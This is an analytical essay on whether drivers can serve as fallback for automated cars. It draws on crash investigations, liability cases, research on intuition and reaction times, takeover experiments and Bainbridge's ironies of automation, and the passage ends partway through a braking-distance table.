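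The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone throughout the trip and failed to monitor the road and the system. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

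The agency's preliminary report, published two months after the crash, gave a slightly different account. According to Urbanism Next's summary, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, the system first registered Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact and determined at 1.3 seconds that it needed to brake hard. Uber had said that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. KQED reported from the preliminary findings that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The final report corrects the times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds and shows that the system could brake fairly hard under some conditions and did sound an alert. This made little difference to Vasquez, because the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

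When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed action suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It reported no increase in false alarms. The new tests show that Uber could solve the interference problem it had earlier avoided by switching off the Volvo's system. But because they ran at no more than 40 km/h, they do not prove that action suppression had been unnecessary at 72 km/h.

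### Selling a car before it can handle everything

A system that drives well on most trips but fails in rare situations needs someone to deal with the failures. If the buyer does that, the manufacturer can sell the system now and improve it later. The philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014) that one reason for a duty on drivers to intervene is that it would let the technology develop gradually.

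This advantage is much greater at Level 2 than at Level 3, where the car has to handle sudden emergencies on its own. A company building a Level 3 system therefore has to solve much of the problem of driverless cars for a product that customers can use only occasionally.

According to TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*, BMW's Level 3 system cost 6,000 euros and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The Level 2 system that replaces it was expected to cost 1,450 euros and works at up to 130 km/h, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In the United States, Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 64 km/h. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that customers had to buy the hardware and then pay 2,500 dollars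 a year to use it.

By late 2026, BMW and Mercedes had withdrawn their systems from their new flagship models. BMW cites weak demand but is continuing development (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). It also acknowledges that the system is expensive to develop and to make comply with regulations (Interia, *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*). Mercedes's spokesman said the company didn't want to offer a system with little benefit for customers when a better one would follow in two or three years. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Drive Pilot's lidar supplier.

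Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, announced in February 2025 that its own Level 3 system was ready. It later shelved the system without releasing it, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). Mercedes's Drive Pilot had been the only certified Level 3 system available to American drivers. BMW and Mercedes had also been the first to sell such systems in Europe, so buyers there have few or no options left.

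BMW and Mercedes publicly attribute their withdrawal to cost, demand and limited usefulness. Fear of being liable for crashes at Level 3 is another plausible reason, but it is an inference. The same Chinese article links the withdrawal to liability, since a manufacturer that takes over responsibility faces higher testing costs and more legal risk. BMW's remark about regulatory costs comes closest to confirming this.

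Google gave up the advantage of an early sale. In the early 2010s it let employees use a prototype for motorway driving, provided that they kept watching the road. Cameras recorded some of them using their phones and even napping. Google stopped developing systems that needed a driver to take over and began to work on cars that could drive without one, a project that became Waymo. This delayed a product by years, but it meant that Google did not have to rely on customers to watch the road.

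### Keeping the liability with the driver

Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, imagines a driverless car that kills a drunken man who trips on the pavement and falls directly in front of it. If a person had been driving, people would have called it an accident, since no reasonable driver could have swerved in time. Without a driver, the programmers go on trial for their code. A supervising driver gives the manufacturer some protection, because legal scrutiny then falls first on what the driver did.

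*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns how far the protection extends. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 100 km/h. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Tesla was to pay about 43 million dollars in compensation and 200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

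Tesla has appealed, and the case was still before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in November 2026. The company argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla because it thinks the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

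If the verdict stands, a driver's obvious fault will not always protect the manufacturer. Tesla's argument shows that the company relies on the driver's responsibility in court, but not that it built a supervised system for that reason.

The same caution applies to a 2022 report by the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before the first impact. This doesn't show that Tesla designed it to do so in order to blame the driver, as some critics suspected, because a system that simply switches off when it can no longer cope would show the same pattern. Switching off so late would not have kept a crash out of Tesla's published statistics either, since they included crashes in which Autopilot had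 been on within the last five seconds. Whatever the reason, a driver who was not already watching could do almost nothing in that time.

Some manufacturers have been willing to accept liability. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would take full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Human fallback doesn't always protect the manufacturer, because the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 too. A company confident enough in its system may decide that accepting liability helps to sell the system.

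### Blaming someone who could not have acted

Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges after the Tempe crash. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The plea agreement allowed the conviction to become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to KTNV's *backup driver in self driving uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and an Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

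The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over what happened. Elish acknowledges that this can happen by accident or intentionally, so the pattern alone is not evidence that anyone planned it.

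Tempe fits this description only in part. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg in time if she had been watching the road, so she did fail to do her job. But Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly, removed her colleague and seldom checked on her. It is hard to justify that she alone has a criminal record.

The premise that responsibility should rest with a person leaves open when it is fair to hold that person responsible. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a duty to intervene is legitimate only if people can intervene.

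1. When the state holds a person responsible for causing a death by inattention, it publicly declares that the person could have prevented it.
2. The state must not declare this when it is false.
3. If users of automated cars typically cannot notice a danger and react in time, it is false of them.

Therefore, if users typically cannot intervene in time, the state may not blame them for failing to do so.

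The second premise draws on the legal philosophers Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who hold that people have a moral right not to be falsely censured as criminals. They call such false blame a form of defamation, and think it particularly serious when it comes from the state. The premise is difficult to reject without accepting that a court may convict people of things they did not do.

The third premise depends on what people can do, which Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin leave to experiments. They expect unfavourable results for sophisticated cars. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If an automated car had one per 2 million, a person who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would have to stay alert for more than 130 years, on average, before an accident. Drivers might also cause accidents by intervening when nothing was wrong.

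Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not reject the duty in every case. If automation reduced accidents by 15 per cent and attentive drivers would reduce deaths by another 15 per cent, drivers would seem to have a moral obligation to watch the road, as long as the law blamed them only for dangers they could reasonably have foreseen and reacted to. By this standard, a court could fairly blame Vasquez, but not the woman on the motorway if her Level 3 car returned control to her two seconds before a crash.

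Users can also bear responsibility for accidents without having to take the wheel. Anyone who uses a car exposes other people to some risk, even if the car does all the driving. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore suggest that users of automated cars could share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, without anyone blaming the individual who was in the car. This shared responsibility would give users no reason to take over in an emergency. Responsibility can justify human fallback only if the person in the car can do something useful in the time available.

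## How good are human intuition and reflexes in an emergency?

A person is most likely to be useful in an emergency if they are already driving and watching the road, and will usually do worse if they first have to look up from a message. Suppose the woman on the motorway is driving the car herself and paying full attention when the broken-down car appears two seconds ahead. If intuition and reflexes help her little even then, they are a poor reason to leave emergencies to people in automated cars.

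### Improvising in the air

People can improvise when something happens that nobody planned for. In *People must retain control of autonomous vehicles* (2018), published in Nature weeks after the Tempe crash, Ashley Nunes, Bryan Reimer and Joseph Coughlin compared cars with aircraft. An airliner flies on autopilot for most of a trip but still carries trained pilots who can take over when the automation fails.

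US Airways Flight 1549 is probably the best example of what such pilots can do. On 15 January 2009, it hit a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The crew had to improvise because the airline had not trained them for losing both engines at low altitude, and the checklist for losing both engines was written for a much higher altitude, where they would have had far more time.

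However, they had a lot of experience to draw on when they improvised. Sullenberger had flown for nearly 20,000 hours. The aircraft's flight computers also helped by preventing him from raising the nose so far that the wings stalled. And he had about three and a half minutes between the bird strike and the water. When pilots later flew the same emergency in simulators for the NTSB's investigation, they reached a runway in about half of the attempts in which they turned back at once. In the one attempt that allowed 35 seconds for working out what had happened, the pilot crashed. Even that short time is more than seventeen times as long as the woman on the motorway has.

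Less than five months later, the crew of Air France Flight 447 had even more time but failed to save their aircraft. They were crossing the Atlantic at night when ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within about a minute. By then the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and began to fall. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning had sounded for almost a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that neither co-pilot had training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

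We cannot judge how often crews cope from one success and one failure, and other crews who met the same sensor fault had kept control. But the flights do show how much we assume when we compare drivers with pilots. Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, work in pairs, and usually have minutes to diagnose a fault at cruising height. Most motorists pass one test, often decades ago, and never practise an emergency again. The comparison therefore supports having a trained person on hand when there is time to think, as when a remote assistant advises a robotaxi that has already stopped, much more than it supports relying on an ordinary driver for the last two seconds.

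### When intuition deserves trust

Sullenberger's judgement was expert intuition, and psychologists have a fairly good account of when people acquire it. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had long studied experts who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition.

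1. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with what will happen next or with what an action will achieve.
2. The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Both conditions follow from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition. A cue brings back a memory that contains the answer. Intensive care nurses can sense that a newborn has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Nobody has comparable intuition about future share prices, because any sign the public could read would already have changed the price.

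Routine driving meets both conditions quite well. Brake lights, a ball rolling into the street and a cyclist's glance over the shoulder are all valid cues. Drivers see cues like these thousands of times and find out within seconds whether they read them correctly. So a good driver's sense that a cyclist is about to turn is probably a real skill.

Even here, drivers can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein call environments where this happens "wicked." For example, a driver may follow too closely for years without a crash and take every safe arrival as evidence that the gap was large enough.

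Sudden emergencies mostly fail the second condition. At the German accident rate that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would have an injury accident about once in 97 years. Near misses are more common, but they give poor feedback, because a driver who braked and just avoided a crash doesn't learn whether steering would have been safer. The first condition is less of a problem. A van that swerves for no visible reason is a valid cue that something is in the lane, and ordinary drivers could presumably learn to react well to such scenes if they got enough practice.

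Some of what a driver learns in thirty years surely carries over to emergencies, but Kahneman and Klein think that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that people are skilled at some tasks in their profession and not at others that look similar. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Drivers also can't tell by feel where their skill ends, because a mistaken intuition can feel just as compelling as a sound one, so a driver's confidence that she would react well is weak evidence that she would.

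In Klein's studies, fire commanders rarely compared options. They thought of one plausible action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Thinking of an action is fast and automatic, but imagining how it would go is deliberate and takes effort. The woman on the motorway may have time only for the first step and have to act on whatever comes to mind.

Experts can often recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern, which is useful in unforeseen situations. A driver may sense something odd about the traffic ahead and slow down without knowing why. This could prevent many emergencies, but it helps a person who has been driving for the past minute much more than one who takes over after the emergency has begun.

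None of this shows that a program would do better. Kahneman and Klein also list conditions for relying on an algorithm, including a body of similar cases and confidence that the designers have listed the right variables. An unforeseen emergency may not meet those conditions either.

### How attentive drivers react

Researchers cannot ethically put people in real danger, so they use simulators, test tracks and reconstructions of crashes. One of the more realistic experiments is described in *Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario* (Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues, 1999). People drove round a test track in Ohio, believing the study was about normal driving. On their fourth pass through a junction, a foam replica of a car slid halfway into their lane from the right. The 192 drivers on dry asphalt were travelling at about 72 km/h and had 2.5 or 3 seconds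 before they would reach the junction. Another 53 drove on a wet, slippery surface at about 56 km/h and had 2.5 seconds.

On average, the drivers began to brake 1.4 to 1.5 seconds after the foam car started to move. Forty per cent hit it on the dry surface and 72 per cent on the wet one. The experimenters had also asked the drivers to use a distance display on the dashboard, so they were watching the road with less than full attention. An undistracted driver might respond sooner.

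The motorway case leaves even less time. If the woman takes 1.45 seconds to start braking at 100 km/h, she has already covered about 40 of the 56 metres. Even if she then brakes fully, at 9 metres per second squared, she hits the broken-down car at roughly 80 km/h. If she responds in one second, she hits it at about 60 km/h, which is much less dangerous.

The figure of 1.45 seconds depends on when timing starts, which on the test track was when the foam car moved. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real conflicts often have no such clear starting point, and describes a proposal to count from the first surprising evidence that a response is needed. The van's brake lights might give the woman such evidence before she can see the obstacle. Attentive drivers can gain a good deal of time from early signs like this, and laboratory reaction times don't include that gain.

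Reflexes may also be too weak. *Braking Behaviour in Emergencies* (1995) argues that because immediate reactions are automatic, they rarely go beyond a driver's everyday movements, but emergencies often require more. The track results fit this. On dry asphalt, only 31 per cent of drivers braked hard enough to lock the wheels or trigger the anti-lock system, although some of the others may have needed less braking because they steered round the foam car. Carmakers have since introduced brake assist, which detects a sudden push on the pedal and applies full braking pressure.

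Even a fast and forceful reaction can be the wrong one. Malaterre (1988) reports in *Braking or swerving*, a French study, that reconstructions of real accidents suggested the right manoeuvre would have given drivers a chance of avoiding the crash in 35 per cent of cases. At junctions, drivers braked when they should have swerved more often. In *Emergency Manuever Experimentation Using a Driving Simulator*, Lechner and Malaterre (1991) confronted 49 drivers with an unexpected emergency at a simulated junction. Most braked, and only one in five avoided the collision. More would have avoided it if more had swerved, whereas reacting faster would have helped little.

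Later research confirms the preference for braking but shows that it varies with the situation. In Mazzae and colleagues' experiment, 94 per cent of drivers on the dry surface both braked and steered, perhaps because the foam car left half the lane open. *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* reports that when a car in front brakes suddenly, the share of drivers who only brake ranges from 15 to 85 per cent across simulator studies. Research summarised in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior* suggests that drivers are more likely to swerve when a collision is less than 1.8 or more than 2.2 seconds away. The woman had two seconds, which is in the range where drivers seem least likely to swerve.

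Malaterre doubted that training people to swerve would make them safer. Braking that fails to prevent a crash still makes it less severe, while a failed swerve may not, and can put the car in somebody else's path. In one of his experiments, people who assessed possible manoeuvres understood the advantages of swerving, but their judgements varied a great deal, even when the same person judged again. Kahneman and Klein give reason to expect this inconsistency from people without practice. A driver who can't reliably tell when a swerve will work may be right to brake, even if an investigator can later show that a swerve would have worked.

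In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) surprised each of 64 drivers in a simulator with an oncoming vehicle that entered their lane. When there was a clear escape path, 39 of 42 drivers avoided the collision, but when there wasn't, only 3 of 22 did. The difference depended largely on how uncertain the other vehicle's path was. An investigator who knows where that vehicle went can easily find the right response, but the driver had to guess. Two of the researchers work for Waymo, which has a commercial interest in how well people drive, though the study does show attentive drivers doing very well when the way out was obvious. Defenders of human fallback most need intuition to help when the way out is not obvious, and the drivers did badly in that situation.

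Some people do not try to avoid a crash. Ju, Kang and Wallraven (2019), in *To Brake or Not to Brake?*, trained 188 students in Korea and Germany to drive a virtual race course as fast as they could. On what the students believed was their timed lap, three pedestrians appeared on a bridge and blocked it, one of them shouting "stop". The event lasted 1.8 seconds on average, and the weak brakes made it impossible to stop in time. Sixty-two students never braked, and five of them said they had panicked and forgotten to.

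However, 41 of the 62 said they ignored the pedestrians because their goal was to finish the course, and six were curious about what would happen. People would presumably behave differently if the pedestrians were real, so the result doesn't show that a third of drivers would fail to brake on a road. The five who panicked are better evidence, but they are under 3 per cent of the sample. Having a driving licence made no significant difference to whether the students braked. This fits the idea that ordinary driving teaches little about emergencies, although a licence is a crude measure of driving experience and a racing game is a poor way to test its effect.

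### Moral choices in one second

If moral judgement works like perception, people should be able to choose consistently even when they have almost no time. Researchers can test this in virtual reality.

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane, and the participants used the arrow keys to choose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each person made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one.

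People's choices were consistent when they had four seconds to decide. A model that gave every obstacle a single value predicted 92 per cent of them, and a simpler model that only distinguished broad categories, such as animals and humans, did about as well. With one second, the first model's accuracy fell to 81 per cent. The researchers estimated the error rate from trials with an empty lane, where hitting the only obstacle was almost certainly unintended. It rose from 2.8 per cent with four seconds to 12 per cent with one.

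Sütfeld and colleagues treat the loss of consistency as an argument for letting algorithms decide. That seems right about carrying out a decision, but the experiment is weaker evidence that time pressure damages moral judgement. The model's accuracy fell by about as much as the errors rose, so people may have had the same values in both conditions and pressed the wrong key more often. The error rates are also imprecise, because only about one trial in nine had an empty lane and the comparison is between roughly twelve errors and three. The researchers pooled everyone's choices, so they could not tell whether individuals became less consistent with themselves or only with one another.

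It makes little difference to the people in the car whether a bad outcome comes from poor values or a clumsy movement, so defenders of human fallback need drivers to both choose well and carry out their choice. The experiment may understate how often drivers would fail to do what they intended, because an arrow key is much easier to use than a steering wheel at speed.

People's values look better in other experiments. In the dilemmas of *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), participants were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. They took the victims' ages into account and would swerve onto a pavement if that saved more lives. But in Ju and colleagues' race, where the students could have spared the pedestrians by steering off the bridge, only one of 188 did. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare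 directly, but part of the explanation may be that the racers didn't notice this option in the less than two seconds they had.

In most virtual dilemmas, the researchers explain the situation to participants beforehand. Sütfeld and colleagues' participants knew before each trial that they would have to choose between exactly two lanes and that the car would hit whatever stood in the one they chose. One second was enough for most of them because they only had to choose. Mazzae and colleagues' drivers, who were not expecting an emergency, took more than a second just to begin braking.

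Choices in virtual reality are also less realistic than they may seem. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared people's answers to traffic dilemmas in virtual reality with their answers to written descriptions and found them largely the same. This is reassuring for researchers who want to know what people think a car should do. But people who read a description are not in an emergency, so the similarity suggests that both methods measure moral opinions rather than how drivers behave when surprised.

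Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), question whether drivers make such choices on real roads. To choose a victim, a driver would have to recognise the dilemma in time and have enough control to steer towards one person and away from another, but not enough to miss both. This combination should be very rare. A driver who has just seen the danger usually tries to avoid a collision, and who gets hurt depends on how that attempt turns out. If so, handing a dilemma to a person would usually produce a startled attempt to brake or steer rather than a moral decision.

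A fast reaction may still express a driver's values without conscious weighing, as when she brakes harder for a child than for a cardboard box. Ju and colleagues suggest repeating their race with non-human obstacles to check whether the students had treated the pedestrians as real. The same experiment could also test this idea. If surprised drivers braked as often and as hard for a pile of boxes as for pedestrians, it would be hard to argue that their reflexes contain a moral judgement.

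## Can someone who was not driving take over in time?

An attentive driver who sees the broken-down car two seconds ahead has barely enough time to start braking hard. The woman on the motorway is reading a message, so she has to take over the driving before she can respond. Human fallback works only if a person in the car can act in time, and experiments have tested this premise more thoroughly than any other in the argument.

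### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the car sounds a takeover request as the van swerves aside. The woman must notice the sound and realise what it means. She has to look up at the road and work out that there is a stationary car in her lane, and perhaps a lorry beside her. She must then choose between braking and steering, put down the phone, and get her hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake before she can act. Afterwards she has to bring the car back under steady control.

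Some of these steps overlap, since she can move her foot while she is still looking. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) treat this as the driver's first conscious input. They distinguish it from getting hands and feet into place, which seems to be largely reflexive and takes about the same time in different situations. But a frightened driver who jerks the wheel also passes the threshold, so a short takeover time does not prove that the driver has understood the scene.

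Drivers take much longer to steady the car than to grab the wheel. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, cite research in which drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. A driver can therefore respond to a takeover request in two seconds and still be steering poorly ten seconds later.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits long before it reached cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong and a human operator has to take over. Designers automate such plants because they think people are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate. Bainbridge argues that automation also deprives operators of what they need to do those tasks.

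People who stop controlling a system by hand lose skill, starting with fine timing. An experienced plant operator brings a process smoothly to its new level with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Someone who has only watched the plant for years may therefore be a beginner again when it fails, and the failure will probably require more skill than usual. People also forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge noted that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. Today's drivers also learned to drive without much automation. Goodall expects people who grow up with automated cars to watch the road even less than today's drivers do.

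Operators also lose track of the current situation. A person in control of a process remembers predictions and decisions about it, not just instrument readings, and these take time to build up. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once has minimal information to go on. A road is much simpler than a chemical plant, and a driver who looks up can grasp most of the scene in seconds. But she has not seen what happened before that, so she may swerve into a motorcyclist who was overtaking her a moment ago and is now in her blind spot.

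Bainbridge argues against relying on the operator to watch all the time, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The evidence comes from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments of the 1940s. In the best known, people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the rare double steps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour but still noticed most, so Bainbridge's conclusion that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible" seems too strong. Even so, missing a modest share of serious faults would be disastrous on a motorway. An alarm can detect faults instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

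Bainbridge finds it even more ironic that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check it.

1. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria.
2. To check in real time that the computer is following its rules, a person would have to keep up with it.

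Therefore a person cannot check such decisions in real time.

Bainbridge accepts that a person can still judge whether a decision looks acceptable. A supervising driver can see that the car is heading for a barrier without knowing how it calculated its path. But if the car often brakes later than she would, she cannot tell whether it will brake late or not at all until there is little time left to take over.

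Monitoring an automated system is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Bainbridge's solutions depend on how much time there is. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. A person can take over if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. For somewhat faster failures, operators may gain time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. But if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, even up-to-date knowledge of the process would be useless, and the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the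 plant.

By this standard, human fallback is reasonable at the end of a motorway but not when a broken-down car appears two seconds ahead. A carmaker could argue that a system which sometimes leaves emergencies to a surprised driver may still prevent more crashes than it causes, and that ordinary cars have no fully reliable automatic response either. That could justify selling the system, but it would not make the driver a good safeguard. Strauch, who had retired from the NTSB, judged in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that decades of research and accident investigations had not resolved the problems Bainbridge raised.

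### How long people take

The largest set of measurements comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of this range reflects how much time people had. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody had reason to hurry. In the most urgent conditions, most of which had a collision eight seconds away or less, the mean was 2.25 seconds. So people can respond somewhat faster when they have to than the overall figure suggests.

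People holding a device also took longer to take over, by an average of 1.33 seconds in experiments that compared them directly with people who weren't. Age had no consistent effect. People were about a second faster the second time they faced a takeover. The overall results are therefore probably too favourable, because most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a driver on the road may face her first urgent takeover after months of uneventful trips.

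Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that gives a rough estimate for the woman on the motorway. For a Level 3 driver who is looking at something else when an audible request warns of an urgent hazard, it predicts an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds. This rises to 2.71 seconds if she is holding her phone, and to about 3.25 seconds if she also has to take account of other traffic, which is more than a second after she would have hit the broken-down car.

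The researchers warn against using such averages to decide how much warning is safe. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and the averages exclude people who never responded. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five used real cars. People may feel less need to hurry in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt.

Takeovers on real roads can be much faster. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from it. But the manufacturers collected these reports while testing their cars, so the drivers were presumably trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road. Their times are a poor guide to how fast someone reading a message would respond.

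Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people under time pressure took over quickly but then braked or steered dangerously hard. Liang and colleagues therefore focus on the time budget, the time from the takeover request until the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what its system can handle. Researchers in the experiments they list as examples recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice, but one of the first studies to test it found that drivers still understood the situation poorly.

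Averaging over most of these examples, Liang and colleagues find that drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond and that the recommended budgets left them another 6 seconds. So more than two thirds of the recommended warning time comes after the driver first touches the controls. Only one of the eleven experiments tested a budget as short as two seconds, and its researchers recommended five. Very long warnings can also be a problem, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

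### Alerts and reminders

Better alerts make people respond faster, and most of the gain comes from using sound or vibration. In the few experiments that made the comparison, people responded about 1.4 seconds sooner with either one than with a purely visual request. But 84 per cent of the conditions in Zhang and colleagues' analysis included a sound, so their averages mostly describe people who had a good alert. Alerts that also indicated where the hazard was did not make people respond sooner, but may have helped them respond better.

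Liang and colleagues suggest that a car could use cameras that monitor the driver to predict how long she will need to take over, and ask her earlier if she is distracted. This could help a lot with planned handovers, but the car can't ask earlier if it has not yet detected the hazard.

Cameras can also help keep a supervising driver's eyes on the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether watching the road is enough. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly behind another car at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal either a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds ahead. This closely resembles the motorway case, except that the drivers were supposed to be watching and could have glimpsed the object earlier, while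 rounding a bend.

The first 30 drivers received only brief instructions and no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked by itself.

The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. They received fuller instructions, and the car reminded them to watch the road whenever they looked away too much. In at least one experiment, a person in the back seat triggered the reminders. In the first group to receive reminders, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Sixty of the drivers also had training that explicitly warned them the car would not detect some obstacles. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. Reminders to keep hands on the wheel did not help, as 9 of the 30 drivers who received them crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who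 had the same training without them.

In interviews, many of those who crashed said they trusted the car or realised too late that it was not going to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in it at 6.2 on average, while the other drivers rated theirs at 3.8. Some of those who crashed had watched the obstacle approach with their hands on the wheel, which misplaced trust explains better than a slow reaction does. However, people may blame a crash on trust because it is less embarrassing than admitting they reacted slowly.

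The 28 per cent crash rate does not by itself show that automation made these drivers worse, because nobody in the study drove manually for comparison. In Mazzae and colleagues' experiment, 40 per cent of people driving manually hit the foam car on a dry surface, at a similar speed and with similar time to react. The obstacles differed too much for a direct comparison, but 28 per cent is not obviously a bad result. Volvo's drivers also knew they were in a test, with staff in the car and no other traffic.

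A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, includes the missing comparison. When a hazard developed, people supervising a Level 2 system braked or steered later than people who were driving, and had less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers had acted before the hazard fully developed. Supervising therefore seems to delay people's responses, even when they are looking in the right direction.

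### Two seconds of warning, and ten

Simple arithmetic shows how much each second matters. Let the car travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with an obstacle 60 metres ahead, and suppose that whoever responds immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The speed at impact is then

v = √(v₀² − 2a(d − v₀t))

where v₀ is the initial speed, a is the braking, d is the distance to the obstacle and t is the response time. The car covers v₀t metres before it begins to slow down, so only the rest of the distance is available for braking. If the number under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

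| Distance to obstacle | Response after | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
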